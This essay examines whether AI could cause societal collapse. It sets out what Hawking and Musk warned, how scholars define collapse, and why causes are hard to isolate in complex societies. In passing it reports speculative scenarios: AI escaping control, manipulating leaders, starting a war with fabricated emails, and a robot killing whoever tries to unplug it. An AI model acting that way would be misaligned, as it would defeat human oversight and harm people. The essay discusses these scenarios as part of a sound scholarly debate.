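# Could AI Cause Societal Collapse? The Warnings, and the Difficulty of Identifying Technological Causes

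## What Hawking, Musk and others warned of, and what collapse means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Since about 2014, a number of well-known scientists and businesspeople have warned that such machines could bring disaster on all of humanity. The most famous are the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Popular retellings often reduce their warnings to the claim that AI could make society collapse.

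That sentence contains two claims, that society would break down and that AI would be the cause. Some scholars of technology and of complex systems object to the second claim. They argue that a society has so many interacting parts that nobody can hold one invention responsible. Some also see the warnings as an example of technological determinism, the view that technology is the main driver of social change and follows its own course. Judging that dispute requires knowing what the speakers said, and most of them were not talking about collapse.

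### Collapse, extinction and disempowerment

Definitions of collapse usually start from *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), in which the anthropologist Joseph Tainter writes that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means roughly how many different offices, ranks, trades and institutions a society has and how closely they are connected, and rapid means within a few decades. Collapse in this sense is primarily a political process, and its signs are weaker central control, less specialised work, less trade and smaller territories. The best-known example is the Western Roman Empire, a single state that had taxed and defended lands from Britain to North Africa. By 476, when the Germanic commander Odoacer deposed the last western emperor, smaller kingdoms held most of those lands.

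The geographer Jared Diamond defined collapse more broadly in *Collapse* (2005), as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity", over a considerable area and for a long time. Because of the "and/or", this definition could include a loss of life on the scale of the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, though most kingdoms and the Church survived. Tainter's definition would exclude it because the political structure held.

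Other scholars prefer "transformation" or "reorganisation" to "collapse", and some of them wrote in direct reply to Diamond. Their main example is the Maya. Divine kingship ended in much of the eastern lowlands and the great building projects stopped, but many cities in the western highlands kept their kings into the sixteenth century, and Maya people and languages remain in the region today. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt went further, arguing that if collapse means the complete end of a political system, it has never happened. Some historians also describe the end of western Rome as a transformation.

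The definition of collapse affects which cases are counted. The social scientist Luke Kemp calculated that dozens of civilisations between 3000 BC and AD 600 lasted about 340 years on average. The shortest-lived on his list was China's Qin dynasty, at 14 years. But the Han dynasty took over much of the Qin system of government within a few years, so the fall of the Qin was hardly a collapse in Tainter's sense. Anyone who claims that AI could collapse society should therefore specify which institutions would fail, over how large an area, and whether people could rebuild them.

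A workable definition takes something from both Tainter and Diamond. Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting and large loss of a society's political and economic organisation, often with many deaths, though people may survive and rebuild. Extinction is the death of all humans. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, and it can happen while courts and shops stay open and people live comfortably. A society can collapse without its people dying out, as when Rome's subjects outlived the western empire. A disempowered humanity might even have better-run institutions than it has now, but they would not be its own. There is a long historical record of collapses, but nobody has observed a human extinction or a takeover by machines.

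### Hawking: the end of the human race

Hawking's first widely read warning appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. He wrote the article, *Stephen Hawking*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The occasion was the science-fiction film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. They argued that creating AI would matter more than anything people had done before, and that it "might also be the last" event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks.

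Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) ordered those risks by how far off they were. The nearest risk was weapons that choose and kill their own targets. The next was economic disruption, and following the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, they expected AI to bring both great wealth and great dislocation. The most distant was a machine smarter than humans that repeatedly improves its own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965. They imagined such technology beating the financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that humans cannot understand. They wrote that AI's impact depends in the short run on who controls it, and in the long run on whether it can be controlled at all.

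The four did not use the word "collapse". Autonomous weapons and economic dislocation could damage a society, but they did not explain how either would make its institutions fail. The "last" event refers to the most extreme risk on their list, a machine that has escaped control. They asked for research, complaining that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the problem seriously.

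Seven months later Hawking was blunter and warned explicitly of extinction. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer, and the BBC had asked him about a new version of the system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, quoted his answer that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that the machine would redesign itself at an increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". But a species can lose a competition and survive in a smaller range, as chimpanzees have done beside humans, so the step from superseded to extinct needs a further reason, which Hawking did not give there.

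The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was more hopeful than Hawking. He expected people to stay in charge for a good while, but said nobody can know whether a machine more intelligent than people would help them without limit, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them. Hawking used almost exactly the same sentence three years later.

Hawking spoke at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 6 November 2017. He told the audience that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*). He also said that people might be "ignored by it and side-lined, or conceivably destroyed by it" (TechRadar, *Stephen Hawking warns AI could ‘conceivably destroy’ civilization*). Being sidelined is disempowerment,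 and "destroyed" most naturally means extinction.

The word "civilization", for what would be destroyed, comes from TechRadar's headline; Hawking himself said "we". He did say AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization" (UPI, 2017), but that describes how bad the event would be, not what would happen. He also named more specific dangers, which The Week's *Stephen Hawking* lists as autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many". Such oppression is close to the opposite of collapse as Tainter defines it, because a successful tyranny needs more central control.

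### Musk: from the demon to the Tablet interview

Musk made his best-known remark about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, when he said, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He was alluding to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but cannot. Theாimage conveys a loss of control without explaining how it would happen. In the same talk, Musk said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Two months later, the BBC quoted that phrase alongside Hawking's warning.

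Philosophers who write about existential risk, following Nick Bostrom, use the term for both human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By this definition, a societal collapse would be existential only if humanity never recovered, so one followed by rebuilding, even after centuries, would not qualify. Musk has continued to use the term. According to Lenta.ru's *Маск назвал искусственный интеллект экзистенциальной угрозой для человечества* (2026), he told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that AI may be an existential threat.

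Musk came closest to describing a social breakdown in July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and contrasted it with car crashes, plane crashes and bad food, which harm some people within a society but not the society itself. This time he also described a mechanism, suggesting that an AI system on the internet could start a war by spreading false news, faking emails and press releases, and manipulating information. This would require neither robots nor a machine that redesigns itself. Such a war could bring down states and leave most people alive, so the warning can be read as one of collapse, although Musk did not use the word or describe what would happen after the war began.

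Later, in 2024 and 2025, Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 or 20 per cent. This is a personal estimate and belongs with the surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI risk. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, asked Musk whether the chance of killer robots finishing off humanity was still 10 to 20 per cent. According to the Chinese journalist 赵 in *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk did not deny it. Asked whether he would board a rocket with that chance of exploding, Musk said yes, and that all anyone can do is make the bad outcome less likely. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) described this exchange as Musk accepting a 20 per cent chance of "annihilation", giving only the top of the range.

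In that interview Musk also described a future that closely fits the definition of disempowerment. He told Minton Beddoes that humans would probably not be in charge in ten years, because it is hard to imagine chimpanzees ruling over a far more intelligent species. Yet he also expected people to have whatever they need or want within the same ten years, as Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported. He considered superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, impossible to stop. Musk's most likely future therefore combines lost control with great comfort, while extinction is a less likely outcome, and neither includes a collapse of society.

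Musk made the latest statement in the first episode of a podcast series about AI, religion and the human future, which the American magazine *Tablet* released on 1 December 2026. Asked where humanity stands in the cycle of civilisations, he said it was at its highest point, at least in technology, and still rising fast. 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), in Chinese, is the closest rendering of what he said about the risks. He said there is always some chance of a great natural disaster or a world war, and that a global nuclear war would set humanity back for a time. He also said a superintelligence could run out of control and destroy all or nearly all of humanity, and that the chance of this is not zero.

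Musk thus described the outcome of nuclear war as a setback, which fits a collapse followed by recovery, and the outcome of AI as annihilation or something near it. Newspapers blurred this distinction. The Russian daily Коммерсантъ's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026) listed natural disaster, world war and uncontrolled AI together as three threats that could destroy modern civilisation. Another Russian newspaper, Ведомости, described all three as bringing humanity to the brink of disappearing in *Маск* (2026). The Emirati newspaper البيان's *تحذير خطير من إيلون ماسك.. 3 كوارث مرعبة تهدد بقاء البشر* (2026) said that technical progress does not make civilisation safe from collapse, though "collapse" is the newspaper's own word.

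The paraphrase has some basis, because Musk did talk about the collapse of Rome in the same interview. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), he said that the Romans could build great aqueducts, but later generations lost the knowledge, and Europe floundered for some 500 years before it overtook Roman technology. Коммерсантъ reported that Musk would not rule out a return of the "dark ages" and wanted backup copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, since a global catastrophe could wipe out what people know. He has already sent Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which are about preserving knowledge through a galactic dark age, into orbit around the Sun on a glass storage medium in a Tesla car.

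Musk used Rome as an example of what people can lose in a catastrophe, not of what AI in particular would do. The example applies to his warning about AI only through the words "nearly all". If an AI system killed most people and then stopped, the survivors would have to keep knowledge alive without the society that produced it, as people did after Rome fell. Musk did not explain how a system would get out of control or why it would kill anyone.

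### The 2015 open letter and the 2024 manifesto

Hawking and Musk both signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute drafted and published on 12 January 2015. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, and both men were on its scientific advisory board. The letter had more than 150 signatories at publication, including Russell, the computer scientist Peter Norvig and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. They expected AI to bring great benefits, perhaps even the end of disease and poverty, and called for research into avoiding "pitfalls", so that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter was milder than the news stories about it, which tended to lead with Hawking, Musk and the word "dangers".

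The letter was mild because Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between researchers who considered superintelligence an existential risk and others, such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided reporting was giving their field a bad name. A prediction of the end of the world was unlikely to get both groups' signatures. The letter did not raise collapse as a concern. The accompanying twelve-page research agenda did raise the loss of control, quoting Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, but only as questions about whether such outcomes were possible and, if so, how they might come about.

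A prominent warning that does use the word "collapse" came from Japan in April 2024. NTT, the country's largest telecommunications company, and the group that publishes the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, the country's biggest newspaper, issued a joint manifesto on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound on request. In the worst case, they wrote, "democracy and social order could collapse, resulting in wars". They were concerned about a loss of trust, not about machines surpassing their makers. They argued that generative AI produces falsehoods as confidently as truths, and that online businesses that depend on attention have little reason to hold them back. People would stop trusting what they read, and then stop trusting one another. Since nobody would gain by being reliable, institutions that depend on trust would fail. NTT and Yomiuri asked for laws to restrain the technology, starting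 with elections and national security.

This is a warning of collapse in the proper sense, because it names institutions that would fail and describes how. Unlike Hawking's warning, it requires no technology that did not exist in 2024. Each step is plausible, but NTT and Yomiuri don't quantify any of them, and Yomiuri, as a newspaper publisher, has commercial reasons to want limits on machines that produce text. Musk also has a commercial interest, as the owner of a competing AI system, Grok. Asking whether AI would be the main cause of such a collapse or only one of several requires defining a few terms.

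### Terms for talking about causes

A *complex system* has many interacting parts, and nobody can predict its overall behaviour by studying each part separately. In the Roman Empire, for example, taxpayers, soldiers and grain ships all affected one another, so even a perfect description of each one on its own would not have been enough to predict whether the empire would last another century.

In a *feedback loop*, the result of a process affects its cause. When the western Roman Empire lost a province, it also lost that province's taxes, so it could pay fewer soldiers and lost more provinces. Other loops counteract the original change. For example, a grain shortage raises the price of grain, which attracts more grain ships and eases the shortage. The self-redesigning machine Hawking warned of would be a reinforcing loop, like Rome's, because each version would be better at designing the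 next.

A *cascade* is a failure in one part that triggers failures in others. The Huns' advance into Europe pushed Germanic peoples out of their lands and over the Roman frontier, and the fighting that followed weakened provinces the Huns had never reached. A cascade need not return to the part where it began. NTT and Yomiuri described a cascade in which false content causes distrust, and distrust causes public order to fail.

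The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the supposed cause. A team led by Joseph McConnell of the Desert Research Institute in Nevada used ice cores to establish that the Okmok volcano in Alaska erupted in 43 BC. Bad weather, failed harvests and famine followed around the Mediterranean, and the historian Appian recorded that the Nile did not flood. Egypt fell to Rome in 30 BC. Whether the eruption caused Egypt's fall depends on what Egypt would have looked like that year if Okmok had not erupted. Historians have to reconstruct that Egypt from what they know about harvests, armies and Roman politics, and two careful historians may reconstruct it differently.

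The eruption probably hastened the conquest by weakening Egypt and increasing Rome's demand for its grain. It was a *contributing cause*, which makes an outcome more likely or worse but isn't enough to produce it alone. Rome also had to want Egypt and have the army to take it. Most causes historians propose for collapses are of this kind, and any part AI played in one would very likely be too. A warning that AI "could destroy" society leaves open whether the speaker means a sufficient cause or a contributing one. Hawking's self-improving machine looks like a sufficient cause, while the spread of false content in the Japanese manifesto could well be only a contributing one.

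A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can make them look causally linked. Around 1200 BC several kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean fell within a short time, and historians long put much of the blame on seaborne raiders known as the Sea Peoples. But drought and famine may have both set the raiders moving and weakened the kingdoms they attacked. In that case the archaeological record would show raids and destruction together even if the raids had done little of the damage. The same problem arises with the Japanese manifesto. A country in political turmoil will probably produce more AI-made fakes, because more people there have a use for them, and its citizens will also trust one another less. Fakes and distrust would then rise together whether or not the fakes had caused any of the distrust.

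## The objection that a technology's effects cannot be isolated in a complex society

It is hard to establish whether fakes cause distrust in one country over a few years, and harder to establish that one technology caused a whole society to collapse. Critics who say the latter is impossible usually give more than one reason. Some say that societies shape their technologies, so technology is not an outside force. Others point out that causes interact, that effects feed back on their causes, or that nonlinear systems may have no regular link between cause and effect. Humanity also has only one history, so there is no other to compare it with. These are separate arguments from different disciplines, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

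### Societies shape their technologies

Historians and sociologists make this argument against technological determinism. Karl Marx wrote a famous deterministic line in 1847, saying that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you a society with the industrial capitalist. Scholars still dispute whether he was a determinist.

The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, who edited *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), distinguished hard determinism from soft. Hard determinism holds that a technology's consequences follow once it enters a society, whatever the people there want. Soft determinism holds that technology is a powerful force, but that a society's politics and culture affect whether people adopt it and how they use it. For example, the printing press helped the Reformation to spread because Luther and his allies wrote thousands of pamphlets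 and printers across central Europe copied them. The same press would have had a different effect in a country without a religious quarrel.

Most critics attack the hard view. The sociologist Claude Fischer (1992) called it a "billiard ball" approach, in which a technology enters a society from outside and sets off a chain of effects. The cultural critic Raymond Williams objected to the same picture in theories of mass media, and held that social movements determine what becomes of a medium. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology researcher danah boyd writes that hopeful predictions can be just as deterministic as gloomy ones. Her examples are the claims that social media will connect the world and that it will destroy democracy.

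Some critics have directed this argument at Hawking and Musk by name, most thoroughly Johnson and Verdicchio in *AI Anxiety*. They begin with warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, and call many such warnings alarmist and unrealistic. They attribute the problem to "sociotechnical blindness", a habit of looking at the program and forgetting the people around it. A trading program, they point out, is only lines of code until people install it in a stock exchange and treat its output as bids. They also discuss a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it. They ask who gave the robot the arms, sensors and weapon-handling software it would need.

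The anthropologist Grant Otsuki (2018) also names both men in *AI doomsday scenarios obscure production outrages of today*. He argues that AI looks autonomous only because people forget the programmers, engineers and miners behind it, including children as young as seven whom Amnesty International found working in Congolese mines. His main complaint is that the warnings draw attention away from these workers, which would be a problem even if the warnings were correct. Lewis (2023), in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, accuses the people who issue such warnings of "an extreme form of technological determinism" and names Musk as a signatory of that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Lewis argues that technologies have changed society only where people adopted them and adapted them to their needs.

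The charge of determinism fits some of the warnings better than others. Hawking, Russell and colleagues asked for research in 2014, which makes sense only if people can change the outcome, so their warning is soft determinism at most. Hawking's remark to the BBC about humans being superseded left out human choices, and Musk's claim in July 2026 that nobody can stop superintelligence is close to hard determinism.

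Even where the charge is fair, it doesn't refute the warning. Tobacco companies, advertisers and friends all help to put a cigarette in someone's mouth, and the smoke still causes cancer. Similarly, AI can be a contributing cause of a collapse even if people made every decision that led to it, and a contributing cause is enough to justify a warning. Johnson and Verdicchio largely accept this. They write that human decisions could put AI out of human control, that this is "already quite real for certain systems", and that switching the machines off will have worse consequences as people come to depend on them. But they would direct the alarm at the people who fund, design and approve AI systems.

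Technology may also be shaped by a few actors rather than by society as a whole. Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, describes "lock-in", the ability of a few actors to force later generations onto a technological path. Digital technology makes lock-in easier because copying it costs almost nothing, and Héder argues that AI makes it easier still because it can be both software and an autonomous agent. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that military and economic competition has a similar effect, since a society that declines a useful technology may lose to one that adopts it. Hard determinism may therefore look roughly right to people who inherit such a decision or whose rivals have already made it.

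The historian G. Pascal Zachary makes a different criticism in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). He agrees that politicians such as Bernie Sanders talk about AI as an outside force, and that this contradicts the view of most specialists. But he quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote some 25 years ago that the specialists' theories are good for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" on present ones. Knowing that a technology could have developed differently is not enough to predict its future effects.

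Critics who name Hawking and Musk rely mostly on this argument about human choices, though a few object on other grounds. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* reports law professor Ryan Calo's view that nothing in the research suggested AI could fully model even a lower mammal's intelligence. Machines could do far less when he made this objection than they can now. The remaining arguments come mainly from people writing about causation or technology in general, and none was written as a reply to Hawking or Musk.

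### Causes interact

When the effect of one cause depends on the presence of another, there is no unique way to say how much of the outcome each one caused. Epidemiologists face this problem whenever a disease has several risk factors. They usually measure a factor's contribution by the *attributable fraction*, the share of the risk that would disappear without that factor. If p1 is the risk with the factor and p0 the risk without it, the fraction is 1 − p0/p1.

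Consider an invented society whose risk of collapse over some period depends on a new technology and on the strength of its institutions:

| | Sound institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the technology | 1% | 4% |
| With the technology | 2% | 20% |

With both the technology and weak institutions, the risk is 20%. Without the technology, the risk would be 4%, so the attributable fraction for the technology is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. With sound institutions, the risk would be 2%, so the attributable fraction for weak institutions is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. The two fractions add up to 170%.

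Both calculations are correct. Of the 20 percentage points of risk, 1 exists without either factor, the technology alone adds 1, and weak institutions alone add 3. The other 15 arise only when both factors are present. Removing either factor removes all 15, so both fractions include them.

The epidemiology paper *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights that always sum to 100%. It assigns them to "causal pies", which are sets of factors that together are enough to produce a case. A simple version for the invented society would assign 5% of the risk to the background, 5% to the technology alone, 15% to weak institutions alone and 75% to the two together. The largest share still belongs to both factors jointly. Splitting it equally would make the technology responsible for 42.5% in all and weak institutions for 52.5%, but nothing about the society requires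 an equal split.

Some totals fail to add up only because of the formula used. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of a population has a factor that doubles the risk of cancer, and a different 30% has one that triples it. A standard formula gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, or about 54% together, although removing both factors would prevent only about 44% of cases. The formula calculates each fraction as if the other factor did not exist. The shares of all cases that would disappear with each factor are 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%. The invented society's fractions are already defined in this second way, so correcting the formula can't bring 170% down to 100%.

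People still read these fractions as shares. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how researchers concluded from fractions of about 25% for the major risk factors of breast cancer that 75% of the disease was unexplained. In the invented society, the same subtraction would leave minus 70% unexplained. Anyone who claims AI was responsible for 80% of a collapse, as if that left 20% for everything else, makes the same error.

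But a warning doesn't have to divide the blame among causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines the fractions for several risk factors by asking what would happen if someone could set each factor to a chosen value. That question has an answer even when causes interact. Removing the technology would cut the risk from 20% to 4%, so about 16 fewer out of 100 such societies would collapse.

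How much the technology adds to the risk depends on a society's institutions. Where they are sound, removing the technology cuts the risk by only 1 point, so a warning is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of society it concerns. Repairing weak institutions would cut the risk by 18 points, slightly more than removing the technology would. A critic could therefore reasonably prefer to work on institutions, but the warning about the technology would still be true. For AI, nobody knows any of the four numbers in the table.

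### Effects feed back on causes

The table also rests on the assumption that the technology doesn't change the institutions. If it weakens them, and they then do less to restrain it, causation runs in both directions. In *Dynamics in Action*, the philosopher Alicia Juarrero argues that when a system acts on itself, and its parts and the whole affect each other, people must stop thinking of causes as colliding billiard balls. In the Japanese manifesto's scenario, fakes make people distrust the news, so they abandon reliable newspapers, and fakes then meet less competition. After a few years, it can seem pointless to ask whether the fakes or the distrust came first.

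One reply is to date each step in the loop. In *Causality in Complex Systems* (1999), the biologist Andreas Wagner considers such loops unproblematic because some time always passes between a cause and its effect. The loop between fakes and distrust then becomes a sequence in which fakes in January cause distrust in February, which makes room for more fakes in March.

In a simple case, the total effect of a first push can then be calculated. Suppose that fakes add one unit of distrust, and each round of the loop adds half as much as the round before. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or 2. More generally, if each round adds a fraction g of the previous one, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original push. None of this distrust would exist without the fakes, so they caused both units, even though the loop added one of them. If g is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and distrust keeps growing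 until something outside the loop stops it.

To separate cause from effect in a feedback loop, researchers need to collect data more often than the loop repeats. If distrust and fakes affect each other within a week, a yearly survey will show little more than the two rising together. A cause can therefore be real even when feedback makes it very hard to measure.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that predictions of technological doom ignore or greatly underrate society's ability to correct itself. He draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's idea that laws, customs, media and institutions provide feedback that lets a society detect and fix its problems. As evidence, he notes that states repressed thinkers long before modern technology, burning heretics and guillotining intellectuals when writers used quills. Britain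 jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for pacifism in the age of the wireless, and today the most technologically advanced Western countries score highest for democracy and human rights. Pinker concludes that norms and institutions, rather than technology, explain almost all the variation in freedom of thought.

This evidence supports a role for institutions, but it can't show that technology has almost no effect. Rich democracies tend to have both advanced technology and strong institutions, so the institutions may mask an effect of the technology. Pinker's comparison would give much the same result if, as in the table, the technology added 1 point of risk under sound institutions and 16 under weak ones. He mentions the possibility that the most malevolent totalitarians could have the most advanced technology, but treats it as hypothetical. He also relied on the narrow abilities of the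 AI systems of his day, which later systems have far exceeded. If nobody can isolate a technology's effects in a complex society, Pinker can't conclude that they are close to zero.

Warnings are part of the feedback too. Zachary recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed and the physicist Leo Szilard mostly wrote, dated 2 August 1939, which told President Franklin Roosevelt that a new type of extremely powerful bomb might be possible. The letter began the events that led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build that bomb before Germany did. The warning therefore helped to produce the bomb, although Germany never made a sustained attempt to build one. A warning can also look mistaken afterwards because people heeded it and prevented the disaster. For both reasons, later events are a poor test of whether a warning was justified when someone gave it.

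### Nonlinear systems may have no regular causes

Wagner, who makes the most radical argument, distinguishes regular causes from singular ones. A regular cause always has the same effect when everything else is equal, as when a disease spreads whenever enough people carry it. A singular cause is a unique event that changes what a system does. His example is the invention of the steam engine, which "profoundly changed the world economy". He argues that scientists want regular causes because only those allow prediction and explanation.

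To find a regular cause, scientists usually need what Wagner calls separability. One variable is separable from another if the effect of changing it does not depend on the other's value. Linear systems have this property. In such a system, each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of all the variables:

dxᵢ/dt = λᵢ₁x₁ + λᵢ₂x₂ + … + λᵢₙxₙ

If someone raises xₖ by an amount d, the rate of change of xᵢ shifts by λᵢₖd, whatever values the other variables have. A researcher can therefore measure the effect without knowing those values, or even knowing that the other variables exist.

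In a nonlinear system this generally fails. Wagner's simplest example has two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − r)(r − 2) − x₂

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − r)(r − 2) + x₁

Here r is the distance from the resting point where both variables are zero, so r² = x₁² + x₂². The system spirals in and comes to rest if r starts below 1, and ends up circling forever at a distance of 2 if r starts above 1.

Whether raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 has a lasting effect depends on x₂. If x₂ is 0.2, r rises from 0.54 to 0.92, and the system still comes to rest. If x₂ is 0.6, r rises from 0.78 to 1.08, and a system that would have come to rest circles forever. If x₂ is 1, r was already above 1, and the system would have circled forever anyway.

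Wagner argues that assuming "everything else being equal" is little help here, because holding x₂ equal requires knowing its value, and anyone who knows that knows the whole state of the system. With thousands of interacting variables, one might need to know all of them. If societies are like this, no law of the form "AI causes collapse" can be true in general. It might hold in one country but not its neighbour, or in one decade but not the next.

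Wagner nonetheless rejects the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1913 proposal to abandon the idea of causation. Nonlinear systems often behave like linear ones within a limited region, as his example does when r stays below 1, and regular causes can still exist there. They can also exist where each part of a system interacts with only a few others. In a ring of magnetic atoms that respond only to their immediate neighbours, predicting the effect of one atom on the next requires knowing the state of just one other atom. That number grows as more of the atoms interact. Societies presumably lie somewhere between the ring and a system in which everything affects everything else, though Wagner's examples come mostly from biology and he does not try to say where societies fall.

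Even outside those regions, a particular cause can have a definite effect. When x₂ is 0.6, the system circles with the push and comes to rest without it, so the push made the difference even though there is no general rule. A warning about AI concerns one civilisation at one time, so AI can be treated as a singular cause, like the steam engine. Doctors likewise regard a known mutation as the cause of sickle-cell anaemia, although Wagner notes that people with the same mutation can be ill to very different degrees, partly because of at least two other places in their genome. Some philosophers also define causation without regularities. Casini's *Causality in Complex Systems* (2012), for example, ties the meaning of causal claims to the inferences they support, and defends this account for complex systems.

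Treating AI as a singular cause makes its effects hard to predict, because the person giving the warning has to know how close society is to a boundary like r = 1, and nobody has the equations for a society. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know that AI will cause a collapse, and a smaller one for someone who says only that it could. It is also a problem for optimists. Someone who saw the system come to rest after the push at x₂ = 0.2 and concluded that such pushes are harmless would be wrong at x₂ = 0.6. In a nonlinear society, the fact that earlier technologies did not cause a collapse is weak evidence that the next one will not.

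### One world and no control group

Researchers find out what a drug does by giving it to some patients and comparing them with others. They cannot test AI's effect on human civilisation this way because there is only one. Historians can identify many things that went wrong before a society collapsed, but they cannot rerun events with one of them missing.

In *Why ask Why?*, a 2013 working paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the economist Guido Imbens go further, arguing that even perfect data would not in general give a well-defined answer to the question of what caused a particular outcome. The political scientist Thomas Pepinsky applied this argument to his own work in *Reverse Causal Questions* (2013). He had claimed that ethnic voting explained the result of Malaysia's 2013 general election, and he acknowledged that this claim went against the norms of his field. Gelman and Imbens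 still see value in asking such questions, as a way to check models and generate hypotheses.

Their distinction helps those who warn of collapse. Gelman (2013), in *Causality and Statistical Learning*, contrasts "What causes Y?" with "What might happen if we do X?" and gives the effects of smoking on health as an example of the second. "Why did Rome fall?" is a question about the causes of an outcome, whereas "How much would AI change the risk of collapse?" is about the effect of a cause, and in the invented society it had a definite answer, 16 points. Historians' disagreement about Rome therefore doesn't show that a future risk can't be judged.

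However, a question can have a definite answer that nobody can find. Doctors learned what smoking does by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, but researchers don't have many similar civilisations to compare. They can run experiments within a society, but a widespread technology also affects the control group. They can instead build models, as climate scientists do when they simulate an Earth without human greenhouse-gas emissions.

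Even a control group does not always allow researchers to isolate an effect. Wagner describes a study in Georgia and Texas of newly released prisoners who received unemployment benefits for six months and could not work during that time. The police rearrested them at almost the same rate as a control group without payments. This could mean that the payments made no difference, or that the money reduced crime, unemployment increased it, and the two effects cancelled out. The experiment measured only the combined effect of receiving benefits and not working, but governments would have wanted to know the effect of each.

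The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument from history in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). He observes that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including catastrophe, as fairly unlikely. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who predicts that AI will kill everyone, and did not mention Hawking or Musk. He still supported AI safety research and had funded some of it.

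The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that wouldn't be a reason to assume we were safe. Listing a hundred possibilities, one of which is that the aliens kill everyone, wouldn't make the chance of that 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely.

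History doesn't provide an agreed starting estimate of the risk either. One could count about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, and put the risk near zero. Alexander replies by counting about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, which would put the risk near 100%. His count is rough and assumes that the newer species was responsible each time. But the count of inventions assumes that AI is one more invention like the others, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

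Cowen's case is better than the fallacy suggests. He doesn't promise that all will be well, and he argues that a long period of stability is ending with or without AI and that AI could help with other dangers. But he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is the kind of long-run forecast he says nobody can make. Alexander has a similar difficulty. He proposes a probability of 50% for any statement we know nothing about, but this treats "true" and "false" as equally likely, and he rejects the same reasoning when someone counts the aliens' possible motives. His own 33% estimate that AI will cause human extinction therefore needs evidence about AI, just as a lower estimate would, because ignorance of causes doesn't justify confidence in either safety or doom.

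Some evidence of that kind doesn't require foreseeing the whole future. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that engineers don't need to know what nuclear power will do to civilisation over a century to predict that a certain design of power station might melt down. They can predict this because they know how the reactor works and which failure would lead to the next. Musk's 2017 suggestion that an AI system could start a war with fake emails and press releases is specific enough to examine in this way. His remark that a superintelligence might run out of control would first need a description of how that would happen.

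## Muskets in New Zealand: a new technology blamed for a social catastrophe

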